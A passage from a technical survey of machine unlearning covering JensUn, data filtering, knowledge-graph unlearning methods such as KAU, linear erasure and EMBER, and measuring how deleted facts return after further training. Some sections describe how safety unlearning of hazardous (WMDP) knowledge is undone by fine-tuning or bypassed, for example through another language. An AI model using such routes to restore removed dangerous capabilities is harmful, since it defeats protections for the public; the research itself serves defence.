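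Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report less damage and very little recovery. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. It measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions and, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, has an upper limit. The divergence also makes the first adjustments small. If the model gives the first word of the refusal a probability q, the size of the gradient is

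q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q).

For q = 0.001, this is about 0.007, while the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 2(1 − q), or almost 2. Such large early changes can damage the model before the retain term has any effect.

The test used 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the *Challenger* disaster. Each question had many wordings, and a fact counted as known if the model answered any of them correctly. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct originally met this standard for 76% of the facts.

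| Method | Unlearning steps | Known after unlearning | After training on unrelated text | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The retain set contained related questions, so the model could have inferred some of the 23% of answers that training recovered after 200 steps of JensUn. But the same training recovered only 3% after 400 steps of JensUn. Unless the longer unlearning also damaged the model's ability to infer, the retained facts must imply very few of the answers.

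In a test similar to Deeb and Roger's, Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned model on the forgotten questions about two of the events and tested it on the other three. It got 5% of those facts right after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Little therefore came back after unlearning with JensUn under these conditions, in models of up to 8 billion parameters and with separate questions in English. Singh and colleagues chose niche facts, which have fewer connections to the rest of the training data than famous ones, so re-derivation was less likely than it would be for a family tie.

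Slow relearning also doesn't prove that a trace has gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that had learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules. The longer this second training lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. This delay began to grow while a simple test of the networks' internal vectors could still detect the rules almost perfectly.

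### Models that never saw the data

A model that never trained on the unwanted documents can't have a hidden trace of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to WMDP's biology questions, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The models' other abilities did not noticeably suffer.

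The researchers treated some unfiltered models with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts the internal vectors for unwanted text. They then gave these models and the filtered ones the same further training on Wikipedia text. The treated models quickly recovered the unwanted knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

This is effectively the retrained-model control, and it suggests that the treated models retain hidden traces. The match is imperfect because such a broad filter probably removed many supporting facts too. The treated models had learned those facts and could have inferred answers from some of them.

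The filtered models also resisted training on the unwanted subject itself for far longer than the treated models did, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate what a model has learned from such training, since always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested the models without showing them the options.

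Filtering doesn't prevent inference. The filtered models did well on questions about a scientific abstract when the prompt included it, so they could still use knowledge supplied by someone else. Some of the evidence may also remain in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models can learn from short passages inside documents, which a document-level filter can catch only by removing a lot of harmless text. The models in *Connecting the Dots* named a city that no training example had identified. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that complete filtering makes a model independent of the excluded data, but the remaining data can still support the same task. A filter that removed every page naming Wyatt as Camila's child might keep her wedding announcement and a biography of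 Wyatt that names his father.

Filtered models also show why the speed of recovery is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for models of up to about a billion parameters. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. It had never seen the removed documents, so its fast recovery can't be evidence that it retained a trace of them. Predicting a paper's text also depends on style and vocabulary, which a model may learn faster than individual facts.

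Recovery can also be slower than in a model that never trained on the data. Glarou and Jaggi trained another model on the same filtered text but added a gradient ascent step on medical documents after every 50 training steps. At the largest size, this model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the model trained only on the filtered text.

### Reading the outcomes

Except in the last row, the table assumes that the further training data does not contain the forgotten facts.

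| Outcome after further training | Hidden trace | Re-derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that nobody can guess return more often than chance allows | Present | Not tested |
| Facts that nobody can guess do not return | None that this training can reveal | Not tested |
| A fact returns in the unlearned model but not in the retrained model | Likely | Not needed to explain the result |
| Facts return equally often in both models | No evidence of one | Likely, unless both models are guessing |
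| Facts return in both models, but more often in the unlearned one | Likely for the difference | Possible for the share that both recover |
| A fact returns in neither model | None that this training can reveal | The models do not infer it, but a person who asks for the supporting facts still might |
| A fact returns after training on the forget set itself | Unclear, because the training may have taught it again | Unclear for the same reason |

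## Why deleted facts return when a knowledge-graph embedding is trained further

Operators of search engines and recommendation systems keep adding facts to their knowledge graphs and training the embeddings on them. This further training can bring back a deleted fact, just as training language models on other text has brought back facts they had forgotten. Embedding models are small enough to retrain from scratch without the deleted fact, so researchers can use retrained models as controls on a large scale.

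### Three ways to unlearn a triple

*Unlearning of Knowledge Graph Embedding via Preference Optimization* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each deleted triple, its program, GraphDPO, replaces the subject or object with a random entity and trains the model to prefer the resulting false triple to the true one. For example, to forget (Bruce Wayne, friend, James Gordon), the model is trained to prefer (Bruce Wayne, friend, Tony Stark). The replacement never comes from the deleted answer's immediate neighbours, whose vectors tend to be similar to its own. GraphDPO also trains on the retained triples around the deleted answer and keeps the neighbours' vectors close to their old values. It succeeds if the model ranks the deleted triples low and the remaining ones high. The researchers wanted to stop other triples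 from implying the deleted one, but for Camila's tie to Wyatt, the retained triples used in training could include the one that names Wyatt's father.

*Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning with Zeroth-order Information* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents ZeroFisher, which estimates how the parameters would have differed if the deleted triples had never been in the training data. The estimated change is H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the loss on the deleted triples and H describes how sharply the total loss curves. With a single parameter, a gradient of 0.2 and a curvature of 4 give a change of 0.05. ZeroFisher approximates both quantities and took 0.48 seconds for RotatE on FB15k-237, while retraining took 25 minutes. Xiao and colleagues judge the edited model by how close it comes to the retrained one. On the standard test triples, the edited model's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was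 0.271 and the retrained model's was 0.281. On the deleted triples, which were tested separately, the original model scored 0.517, the retrained model 0.325 and the edited model 0.488, so the edit lowered the score by only 15% as much as retraining did. On YAGO3-10 the figure was 21%.

MetaEU replaces the vectors of the affected entities with newly generated ones. It first averages vectors for the kinds of relation an entity has, since an entity with an employer and a father is evidently a person, and then adds information from the entity's neighbours. The generator is trained on many small pieces of the graph, with their entities treated as unseen, so that it can handle new requests without being trained for each one. *Learn to Unlearn* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the new vectors to score lower on the deleted triples than even the retrained model does. The retrained model never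 trained on those triples and so already has no trace of them, which means that a lower score does not show better erasure, although the paper treats it as a sign of that. A lower score means that the edit also counteracts what the retained facts imply, and an unusually low one could help an observer guess which facts someone had asked to delete.

### What a model still recovers after retraining

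Fazel and colleagues tested GraphDPO and ZeroFisher on two graphs, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-L. CoDEx-L comes from Wikidata and has 77,951 entities but only 69 relations. They used the embedding models TransE, RotatE and TransH. TransH is a variant of TransE that projects both entities onto a plane specific to the relation before it adds the relation's vector, so an entity can occupy different positions for different relations.

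They deleted a random 10% of the training triples from each graph (27,211 from FB15k-237 and 55,119 from CoDEx-L). They also withheld about 2% of the training data from both the original and the retrained model for later use.

The table gives each model's MRR on deleted triples before any further training. The share kept is the retrained model's score divided by the original model's. The last column gives the retrained model's score on the standard test triples.

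| Data set | Embedding | Original model | Retrained model | Share kept | Retrained model, test triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.273 | 0.221 | 81% | 0.214 |
| | TransH | 0.255 | 0.210 | 82% | 0.205 |
| | RotatE | 0.308 | 0.213 | 69% | 0.220 |
| CoDEx-L | TransE | 0.235 | 0.149 | 63% | 0.149 |
| | TransH | 0.241 | 0.151 | 63% | 0.153 |
| | RotatE | 0.278 | 0.155 | 56% | 0.157 |

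The retrained models kept between 56% and 82% of the original score on facts they had never seen. They scored almost the same on deleted triples as on test triples, as one would expect if a deleted fact is no different from any other missing fact for a retrained model. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the shares were somewhat lower, at 63% on FB15k-237 and 49% on YAGO3-10.

RotatE's share is lower because the original RotatE had fitted the deleted facts more closely. After retraining, RotatE scored about as well on them as TransE did. The shares on CoDEx-L may be lower because there is less evidence about each entity. An average entity appears in about 14 training triples there, compared with 37 on FB15k-237.

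These shares are the most direct measure of re-derivation in embedding models, but they describe an average score, so a share of 81% doesn't mean a model can still answer 81% of the questions it could answer before. Some of the score also comes from guessing common answers. On FB15k-237's test triples, a model from Toutanova and Chen that ignores the entity in the question did better than all three retrained models.

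Other features of the experiment probably make the shares underestimate what someone could recover. Its RotatE model scored 0.220 on the test triples, compared with 0.338 for Sun and colleagues' RotatE, so a better-trained model might recover more of the deleted facts too. But a request to erase everything about a person would remove more of the evidence than a random 10% deletion.

### Measuring the return

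Fazel and colleagues then trained the unlearned and retrained models for 20 more passes through a set of true facts. The set contained no deleted triples, but it included retained triples about the entities in the deleted facts they were testing and some of the triples they had withheld from both models. They tried 48 versions of this training, varying the learning rate and the amount of each kind of data. For each unlearning method, they picked the version that did the most damage on 500 deleted facts and reported the results on another 500.

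Their main measure, leakage, compares how much the two models' scores on the deleted facts rise:

leakage = rise in the unlearned model's MRR − rise in the retrained model's MRR.

Suppose an unlearned model goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and the retrained model goes from 0.11 to 0.14. The leakage is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07.

Leakage doesn't measure where the unlearned model started. If a model that had forgotten nothing went from 0.27 to 0.30 while the retrained model went from 0.22 to 0.25, both would have gained 0.03 and leakage would be zero. Similarly, when the researchers removed the forgetting step from their own method, leakage was only 0.001, even though the model had forgotten less than half as much as the retrained one. Leakage is therefore useful only alongside the score at release, before further training begins.

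At release, GraphDPO's models scored close to the retrained ones on FB15k-237. For TransE the two scores were 0.230 and 0.221. The further training then separated them. These are the average results over seven runs on FB15k-237, where small mismatches come from rounding:

| Embedding | Method | Rise, unlearned model | Rise, retrained model | Leakage | Leakage as a share of "erased knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
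| TransE | GraphDPO | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 76% |
| | ZeroFisher | 0.093 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 129% |
| TransH | GraphDPO | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 134% |
| | ZeroFisher | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.069 | 234% |
| RotatE | GraphDPO | 0.095 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 63% |
| | ZeroFisher | 0.101 | 0.015 | 0.086 | 84% |

The retrained model's rise varies within each embedding because each method is tested with the further training that is worst for it. ZeroFisher's averages combine very different results. With the same settings, it sometimes caused little forgetting and sometimes pushed the deleted facts far below the retrained model's level.

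The percentages in the last column are shares of what Fazel and colleagues call "erased knowledge", the gap between the original and the retrained model at release. This gap is only part of what someone could learn about the deleted facts from the original model. A figure above 100% means that the excess rise was larger than the gap. On the facts in this test, the gap was about 0.10 for RotatE and only 0.03 for TransH, so GraphDPO leaked more on RotatE even though its percentage there is less than half as large.

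In one TransE run, the extra training raised the retrained model's score on the deleted facts from 0.224 to 0.262, and the GraphDPO model's score from 0.229 to 0.317. The score of the original model, which had trained on those facts, works out at about 0.28. The GraphDPO model therefore started out close to the retrained model but ended up ranking the deleted facts higher than the original model did. A developer who checked it only at release would have missed this.

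The retrained model's gain matters just as much for the question of inference. In the TransE run, the retrained model recovered about two thirds of what retraining had removed. With TransH, retrained models gained up to 0.039 on average, more than the 0.03 that retraining had removed. They ended up ranking the deleted facts better than the original model had, despite never having seen them, probably because the extra training concentrated on the surrounding facts. A deleted fact's return to its original score, or even above it, therefore does not prove that a hidden trace existed.

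### How repairs undo an edit

The Flores family example shows how this can happen in TransE. Camila is at (0, 0), her husband Xavier is at (2, 0), and Wyatt is at (1, 1). The vectors for "child" and "father" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). To make the model forget that Wyatt is Camila's child, an unlearner moves Wyatt to (1, 3). The distance between Camila + child and Wyatt grows from 0 to 2, so the triple now looks false.

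But Wyatt has only one vector, and his father triple uses it too. Wyatt + father is now (2, 2), which is 2 away from Xavier. When the operator trains the model further on true facts, the father triple has a large loss, and reducing it moves Wyatt's vector back down. If Xavier stays where he is, the father triple fits again only when Wyatt is back at (1, 1), where the deleted triple also fits, even though the new training data doesn't include it.

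In this example, a retrained model would have placed Wyatt at (1, 1) from the start. Real graphs usually leave more freedom in where the vectors can go. Training the original model used some of that freedom to fit the deleted facts, and an edit disturbs many retained triples around them. Repairing these triples can pull the vectors back towards the original arrangement, which fits the deleted facts better than the retrained model's does. The update also moves the retrained model's vectors, but there is no edit for it to undo.

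To find which vectors were responsible, Fazel and colleagues built hybrids of a TransE model before and after the further training. Hybrids that took only the vectors for entities in the deleted facts from the later model reproduced 95% to 105% of the rise, while those that took only the relation vectors reproduced less than 10%. This rules out the relation vectors as the main cause, but it barely narrows down which entities matter, because 11,412 of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237 appeared in at least one deleted fact. The retrained model's gain came through the same entity vectors, so the location of the change alone can't show whether a model kept a hidden trace of the deleted facts or re-derived them.

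Deleted facts can return even when the further training uses only new facts. When TransE was trained further on only 6,000 triples that were not in any model's earlier training data, GraphDPO still had 68% of its usual leakage and ZeroFisher had 79%. An operator therefore could not avoid the problem by training only on additions to the graph.

### Forgetting with the next update in mind

Fazel and colleagues designed Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning (KAU) to make edits that the next update will not reverse. It changes only the vectors of entities in the deleted facts. At each step, it predicts where further training would move these vectors and calculates the deleted fact's distance at the predicted positions. It then adjusts the current vectors until the distance is large enough at both the current and predicted positions.

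The prediction relies on the tangent kernel, a table of how much a small amount of training on one fact changes the score of another. The table is easier to use for these embeddings than for a large language model. In these embeddings, a triple's score depends on only three vectors, so two triples influence each other only if they share an entity or a relation. In a large language model, a training example can affect almost every parameter.

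A developer doesn't know which facts the next update will contain, so KAU draws a new sample of the retained triples around affected entities at every step. Each triple has a 20% chance of inclusion. KAU also invents some triples to stand in for unseen facts. To invent one about Wyatt, it would choose a relation he already has, propose four entities that occur with that relation elsewhere in the graph, and keep the one that the original model scored as most plausible.

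How far KAU pushes a deleted fact depends on the original model. If that model gives the fact a distance of 3 and a fairly plausible false triple a distance of 5, a setting of 15% makes the target distance 3 + 0.15 × (5 − 3) = 3.3. KAU stops pushing once the fact reaches that distance. Another part of the loss penalises changes to the scores of retained facts, so less needs correcting in the next update.

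To explain which edits last, Fazel and colleagues use a simplified model in which scores change in proportion to the vectors. Each possible direction of change has a number λ, which measures how strongly a move in that direction alters the scores of the facts in the update. Another number, σ, stands for how short the update is. The share of an edit that survives is

σ / (λ + σ).

If σ is 1, an edit in a direction with λ = 9 keeps 10% of its size, and an edit in a direction with λ = 0.25 keeps 80%. Doubling the length of the update halves σ to 0.5, and the edits then keep about 5% and 67%. If λ is 0, the facts in the update don't depend on that direction, so the whole edit survives.

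Suppose moving Wyatt's vector one unit in either of two directions would weaken a deleted fact equally well. An ordinary unlearning method doesn't favour either direction. If it moves the vector one unit in each, 0.9 of the 2 units remain after the first update. If it moves the vector 2 units in the direction with λ = 0.25, 1.6 remain. KAU's training favours this second kind of edit.

The same reasoning limits what KAU can do for Camila. If the retained facts determine a deleted fact, every direction that weakens it also disturbs at least one of them. In the two-dimensional example, any move that separates Wyatt from Camila + child also damages his father triple, the marriage triple or the facts about other families that define "child". The next update will repair that damage and restore the deleted fact. KAU can make the forgetting last only for the part of a fact that the rest of the graph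 doesn't determine.

### How much KAU reduces leakage

KAU leaked less than GraphDPO in all six tests:

| Data set | Embedding | GraphDPO leakage | KAU leakage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.044 | 0.022 | 51% |
| | TransH | 0.039 | 0.021 | 46% |
| | RotatE | 0.064 | 0.024 | 63% |
| CoDEx-L | TransE | 0.052 | 0.021 | 59% |
| | TransH | 0.062 | 0.031 | 50% |
| | RotatE | 0.100 | 0.018 | 82% |

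ZeroFisher leaked more than GraphDPO in every case, with leakage of 0.108 to 0.144 on CoDEx-L. KAU's scores on the deleted facts at release were within 0.007 of the retrained model's in all six tests, so its advantage did not come from forgetting less. KAU also preserved more of the other facts. For RotatE on CoDEx-L, its MRR on retained triples was 0.305, compared with 0.202 for GraphDPO and 0.324 for the retrained model.

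Two more retrained models with different random starts gave similar results on FB15k-237, where the reduction stayed between 44% and 67%. KAU's leakage was still several times larger than the variation between the retrained models, so some trace of the deleted facts evidently remained. But most of the return after KAU came from re-derivation. On FB15k-237, the retrained model's rise was about two thirds as large as KAU's and a third to under a half as large as GraphDPO's, so re-derivation accounts for a larger share of the return as the unlearning improves.

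The predictions behind KAU are rough. Fazel and colleagues compared them with the actual changes for 1,000 deleted facts in a TransE model and found a correlation of 0.53. On average, the method predicted almost no recovery, although the facts clearly recovered. It was better at identifying which facts were most at risk. The 20% of facts with the highest predicted recovery moved back by 0.46 on the distance scale, while the 20% with the lowest barely moved.

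The rough predictions still reduced leakage. In a separate TransE experiment that compared versions of KAU at a similar depth of forgetting, leakage was 0.011 with the full method and 0.025 without the predictions. It was 0.015 without the invented triples and 0.016 without the penalty for changing retained facts.

### Defences from other networks

Fazel and colleagues took three defences against relearning from work on language and image models and added them to GraphDPO on FB15k-237. The first changes the parameters to weaken the deleted facts, but only in directions that leave the retained facts' scores unchanged to a first approximation. The second, sharpness-aware minimization, favours edits that still work when the parameters shift slightly. The third, tamper-resistance training, simulates further training and penalises any recovery of the deleted facts.

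None of the three defences reduced GraphDPO's leakage by more than 11%, and on RotatE none reduced it at all. KAU leaked 43% to 61% less than the best of them. GraphDPO may have been a poor base for these defences, since it had already disturbed many retained facts. The researchers therefore also replaced KAU's own forgetting step with each of eleven alternatives. These did better, but the best still leaked 0.015 on TransE, compared with 0.011 for unmodified KAU.

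The strictest alternative allowed only changes that left every retained fact about an entity undisturbed. It leaked 0.016, probably because the update also contained new facts. A change that doesn't affect any fact already in the graph may still affect one added later, and training on that new fact can then reverse the edit. KAU's invented triples are meant to cover this case, but their usefulness depends on how well the program predicts which facts will be added.

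All these tests used ordinary updates fixed in advance. An attacker who knew how KAU works could choose training data to recover a deleted fact, for example by concentrating on facts that depend on the directions KAU favors. This could cause more leakage than the tests found.

### What zero leakage would leave

Zero leakage means only that a method matches retraining, so people may still be able to infer the deleted fact. If a future method matched the retrained TransE model on FB15k-237 at release and had no leakage afterward, its model would still start with 81% of the original score on the deleted facts. Each update could then raise that score as much as it raises the retrained model's.

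For graphs of this size, a developer can get zero leakage by retraining. Retraining took four minutes on CoDEx-L with TransE, compared with 73 seconds for GraphDPO and 13 for KAU. Faster methods matter more for graphs such as Google's, which Xiao and colleagues put at 500 billion facts about 5 billion entities, or for operators who receive deletion requests all day.

A growing graph can supply new evidence for deleted facts even after retraining or better unlearning. In the TransE test with only unseen facts, the retrained model's score on the deleted facts still rose by 0.011 to 0.015. Suppose a developer had removed both Camila's tie to Wyatt and the triple naming Wyatt's father. If the next update named Xavier's daughter Dana as Wyatt's sister, the model would again have a route from Camila to Wyatt. The developer would have to search again for supporting facts whenever the graph gained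 new facts about the family.

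## Erasing directions and features from the embeddings themselves

KAU weakens a deleted triple by training the vectors of the entities in it. A more direct approach is to find the part of a vector that carries the unwanted information and subtract it. Researchers first tried this on the vectors of single words.

### Gender in word vectors

A word embedding gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Vectors trained on news text also pick up stereotypes, so "nurse" ends up closer to "she" than to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's bias by the dot product

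w · (he − she),

where w is the word's vector. For words that have no gender by definition, they set the component along a gender direction to zero. Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors that concentrated gender in the last entry, which users could then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tried to recover the gender associations after both treatments. They took the 500 words most biased towards each gender before treatment and had a program sort all 1,000 into two clusters, using only their treated vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

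| Vectors | Clusters match gender | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi, before treatment | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Bolukbasi, after treatment | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Zhao, ordinary vectors for comparison | 100% | 98.7% |
| Zhao, after treatment | 85.6% | 96.5% |

For example, suppose word vectors have three entries, the first of which is the gender direction, and "nurse" is (−0.4, 0.9, 0.1), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) and "captain" is (0.4, 0.2, 0.9). Setting the first entry to zero removes the measured bias, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". Anyone who knows the gender stereotype for one of these words can guess the stereotype for its neighbours.

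Some of this similarity comes from facts that nobody meant to delete, such as the kinds of workplace nurses and receptionists share. The rest may be a hidden trace of gender itself. Gonen and Goldberg didn't train vectors on text without gendered words, so their results can't distinguish the two sources. They also tested the most biased words, for which recovery is easiest.

### What linear erasure proves

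A linear reader is a program that multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear reader can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. To hide gender from every linear reader, an edit must therefore make the average vector for women equal the average for men.

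One direction of the proof shows that if both classes have the same average vector, a linear reader can't beat a constant guess. A linear reader's average output for a class is its output for the class's average vector, so its average output is the same for both classes. The usual training losses are convex, so the reader's average loss on each class is at least the loss from always guessing that shared average.

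LEACE makes the average vector the same for every value of the concept, with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions correlated with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes/no concept, this removes a single direction.

A nonlinear classifier can still recover the erased information. Suppose that after erasure, some entry of the embedding is −1 or 1 equally often for one class and always 0 for the other. Both averages are 0, but squaring the entry separates the classes perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

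The theorem also covers only a reader that uses one vector at a time. If a developer used LEACE to hide which people have children, someone could still add the step for "father" to Wyatt's vector and perhaps get a vector close to Xavier's, which would reveal that Xavier has a child.

Requiring equal averages is too strict for a fact about one person. Suppose the concept is "is Wyatt Ross's mother", which applies only to Camila. The average vector of her class is then her own vector, so LEACE would have to replace it with the average of everyone's vectors. That would also erase her marriage, job and birthplace from the vector. Linear erasure suits properties that many entities share, but Camila's request concerns a relationship between two people.

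Even for a shared property, the harm to the model's predictions from erasing it depends on how much the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

### What a retained label still gives away

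Removing a property from the average vectors can fail in a different way when the property is correlated with something the developer wants to keep. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings can also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The researchers separate what the diagnosis alone implies about the tube from what the embedding adds among patients with the same diagnosis. The first corresponds to re-derivation from a retained fact, and the second to a hidden trace.

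Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without one. Someone who knows only which patients have a collapsed lung can rank a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. No edit to the embeddings can lower this figure if the diagnosis can still be read from them.

He and colleagues prove that an edit can't hide the tube from linear readers both overall and within each diagnosis if it keeps any linear signal for the diagnosis. With the percentages above, let m₁ be the average vector for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ the average for the others, and assume that the tube makes no difference to either. The averages for patients with and without a tube are then

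0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀,

and they differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀). They are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear reader can't detect a collapsed lung either.

LEACE equalises the overall averages, so it leaves a difference within each diagnosis. In chest X-ray embeddings treated with LEACE, He and colleagues found that the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An attack on these embeddings did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which could be mistaken for proof of privacy. Remaining within-group differences may also explain why, after Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors of short biographies, a newly trained classifier still recognised men and women in the same profession at different rates. The average gap was 0.158, compared with 0.198 before erasure.

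TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovers most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE loses, with about as little leakage within each diagnosis. But it deliberately keeps the diagnosis readable, along with everything the diagnosis implies about the tube. If the retained label were the supporting fact in Camila's case, TC-LEACE would preserve it.

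### Subtracting a concept from its words

Unlearning can also target a language model's token embeddings. Methods such as RMU change the layers above them but not the embeddings themselves. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that this makes relearning easier, and in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* they developed EMBER, which edits the token embeddings in three steps.

1. **Factorize.** The program collects the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It then approximates each token's embedding as a weighted sum of shared vectors, called features. There are 100 features for the smaller model and 200 for the larger one, and each may contribute to only 1% of the tokens.
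2. **Identify.** For each feature, the program compares its average weight in tokens found only in the concept sentences with its average weight in tokens found only in the neutral ones. It keeps features with a ratio above 2. A language model then describes each feature's tokens without knowing the concept, and judges in a separate step whether the description fits.
3. **Subtract.** The program removes the chosen features from the embeddings of the concept's tokens and leaves all other embeddings unchanged.

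Suppose the embedding of "wand" is 0.6 times a feature for Harry Potter, plus 0.3 times a feature for wooden objects, plus a small error. The edited embedding is

e − δ · 0.6 · (Harry Potter feature),

where δ sets the strength. With δ = 1 the Harry Potter part disappears and the wooden object remains. But erasure improved rapidly up to a δ of about 50 on average, and at that strength the weight goes from 0.6 to −29.4. Strong settings therefore push the token far in the opposite direction, which is more than removing a component.

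The researchers tested 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and the Second World War, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%. For the relearning test, they trained the edited models on paragraphs about the concept that left out direct answers to the questions. CRISP and SNMF in the table are methods that suppress or remove features in the model's layers. These are the results for Llama:

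| Method | Concept questions | After relearning | Questions on similar topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | – | 92.4% |
| Random noise in the same embeddings | 76.9% | – | 90.6% |
| Same embeddings replaced by the average | 69.6% | – | 88.4% |
| EMBER | 45.8% | – | 85.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 78.0% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 81.6% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 76.6% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 79.2% |
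| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 76.4% |

EMBER did much better than noise or averaging on the same tokens, so the direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens. But EMBER alone left the model well above chance. The 35% after relearning came from combining EMBER with SNMF. A model that knows some answers and guesses the rest would score 35% if it knew about 13% of them, and 70% if it knew 60%. The result also varies somewhat. On five of the concepts, with five random starts each, the combination averaged 41% after relearning.

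The test has no retrained model for comparison, so some of the recovery may be inference from the paragraphs. EMBER also has gaps that a determined user could exploit. It edits English tokens, so a question in another language might get around it. In a model that stores separate vectors for reading and writing tokens, it changes only the reading vectors.

### A concept is easier to erase than a tie

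EMBER can find Harry Potter because the concept has its own vocabulary. "Hogwarts" is rarely used outside the books, so changing its embedding does little other damage to the model. "Harry" has other uses. After one edit, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but no longer recognised Harry Potter. Erasing a concept sometimes also damaged responses on related topics. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day from Llama, it described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

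No token is unique to the fact linking Camila Flores to Wyatt Ross. The tokens in their names also appear in other people's names, and "child" appears in facts about every family. Removing everything about either person would erase too much, because the model must retain information about both. A name's embedding also holds only part of the information a model stores about a person, since Ravfogel and colleagues found facts easiest to read in the later layers.

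A developer could still treat Camila as the concept to erase. That would also remove her marriage and so block the inference, but it would damage the model's other knowledge of her as much as Yamashita and colleagues' method does. Suslik and colleagues themselves doubt that token embeddings are a good target for very narrow or rare concepts, and a private person is likely to be such a concept.

### Edits that avoid retained knowledge

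Other methods define what an edit may not touch. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2026), the edit may move the parameters only in directions that leave the loss on retained examples unchanged. For a small step Δ, that loss changes by about

g · Δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss on a retained example. The change is zero if the step is orthogonal to g. The method, GU, therefore splits each unlearning step into a part that the retained gradients can produce and a part orthogonal to all of them, and uses only the orthogonal part for forgetting.

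Suppose that, in two dimensions, the retained gradient is (1, 0) and the unlearning step is (3, 4). GU applies (0, 4). The rate of forgetting falls from 3² + 4² = 25 to 4² = 16, but small steps barely affect the retained example. Larger steps can still affect it, because the guarantee ignores curvature. The guarantee also covers only the retained examples in the sample that the program uses.

*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) had introduced a similar projection, OrthoGrad, which uses the gradient of each retained example separately. A step orthogonal to the average gradient can still change the loss on individual examples. If two retained gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0). A step of (0, 1) is orthogonal to that average, but it increases the loss on the first example and lowers it on the second.

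Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight unlearning methods on TOFU. They measured extraction strength, or how easily a model reconstructs an answer from a limited prompt. For one variant of NPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama, GU lowered extraction strength from 0.247 to 0.109 on the forget set and raised it from 0.607 to 0.798 on the retain set. Most combinations improved with GU, though in a few the model forgot slightly less.

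Protecting retained knowledge can also preserve what the developer wanted to remove. Weighted gradient ascent lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions from 44.5% to 24.6%, but accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects also fell to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. With GU, the model scored 55.0% on the academic test and 38.2% on the security questions, which suggests that much of the apparent forgetting had come from general damage to the model.

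For Camila, the outcome depends on what the retain set contains. If it includes her marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father, GU protects the two facts that reveal her tie to Wyatt. A large model can usually still be changed in some direction that stops it from answering the direct question, but it will continue to supply the facts that imply the tie. If the supporting facts fix the target completely, as in the two-dimensional TransE example, no safe direction remains and GU can't weaken the target.

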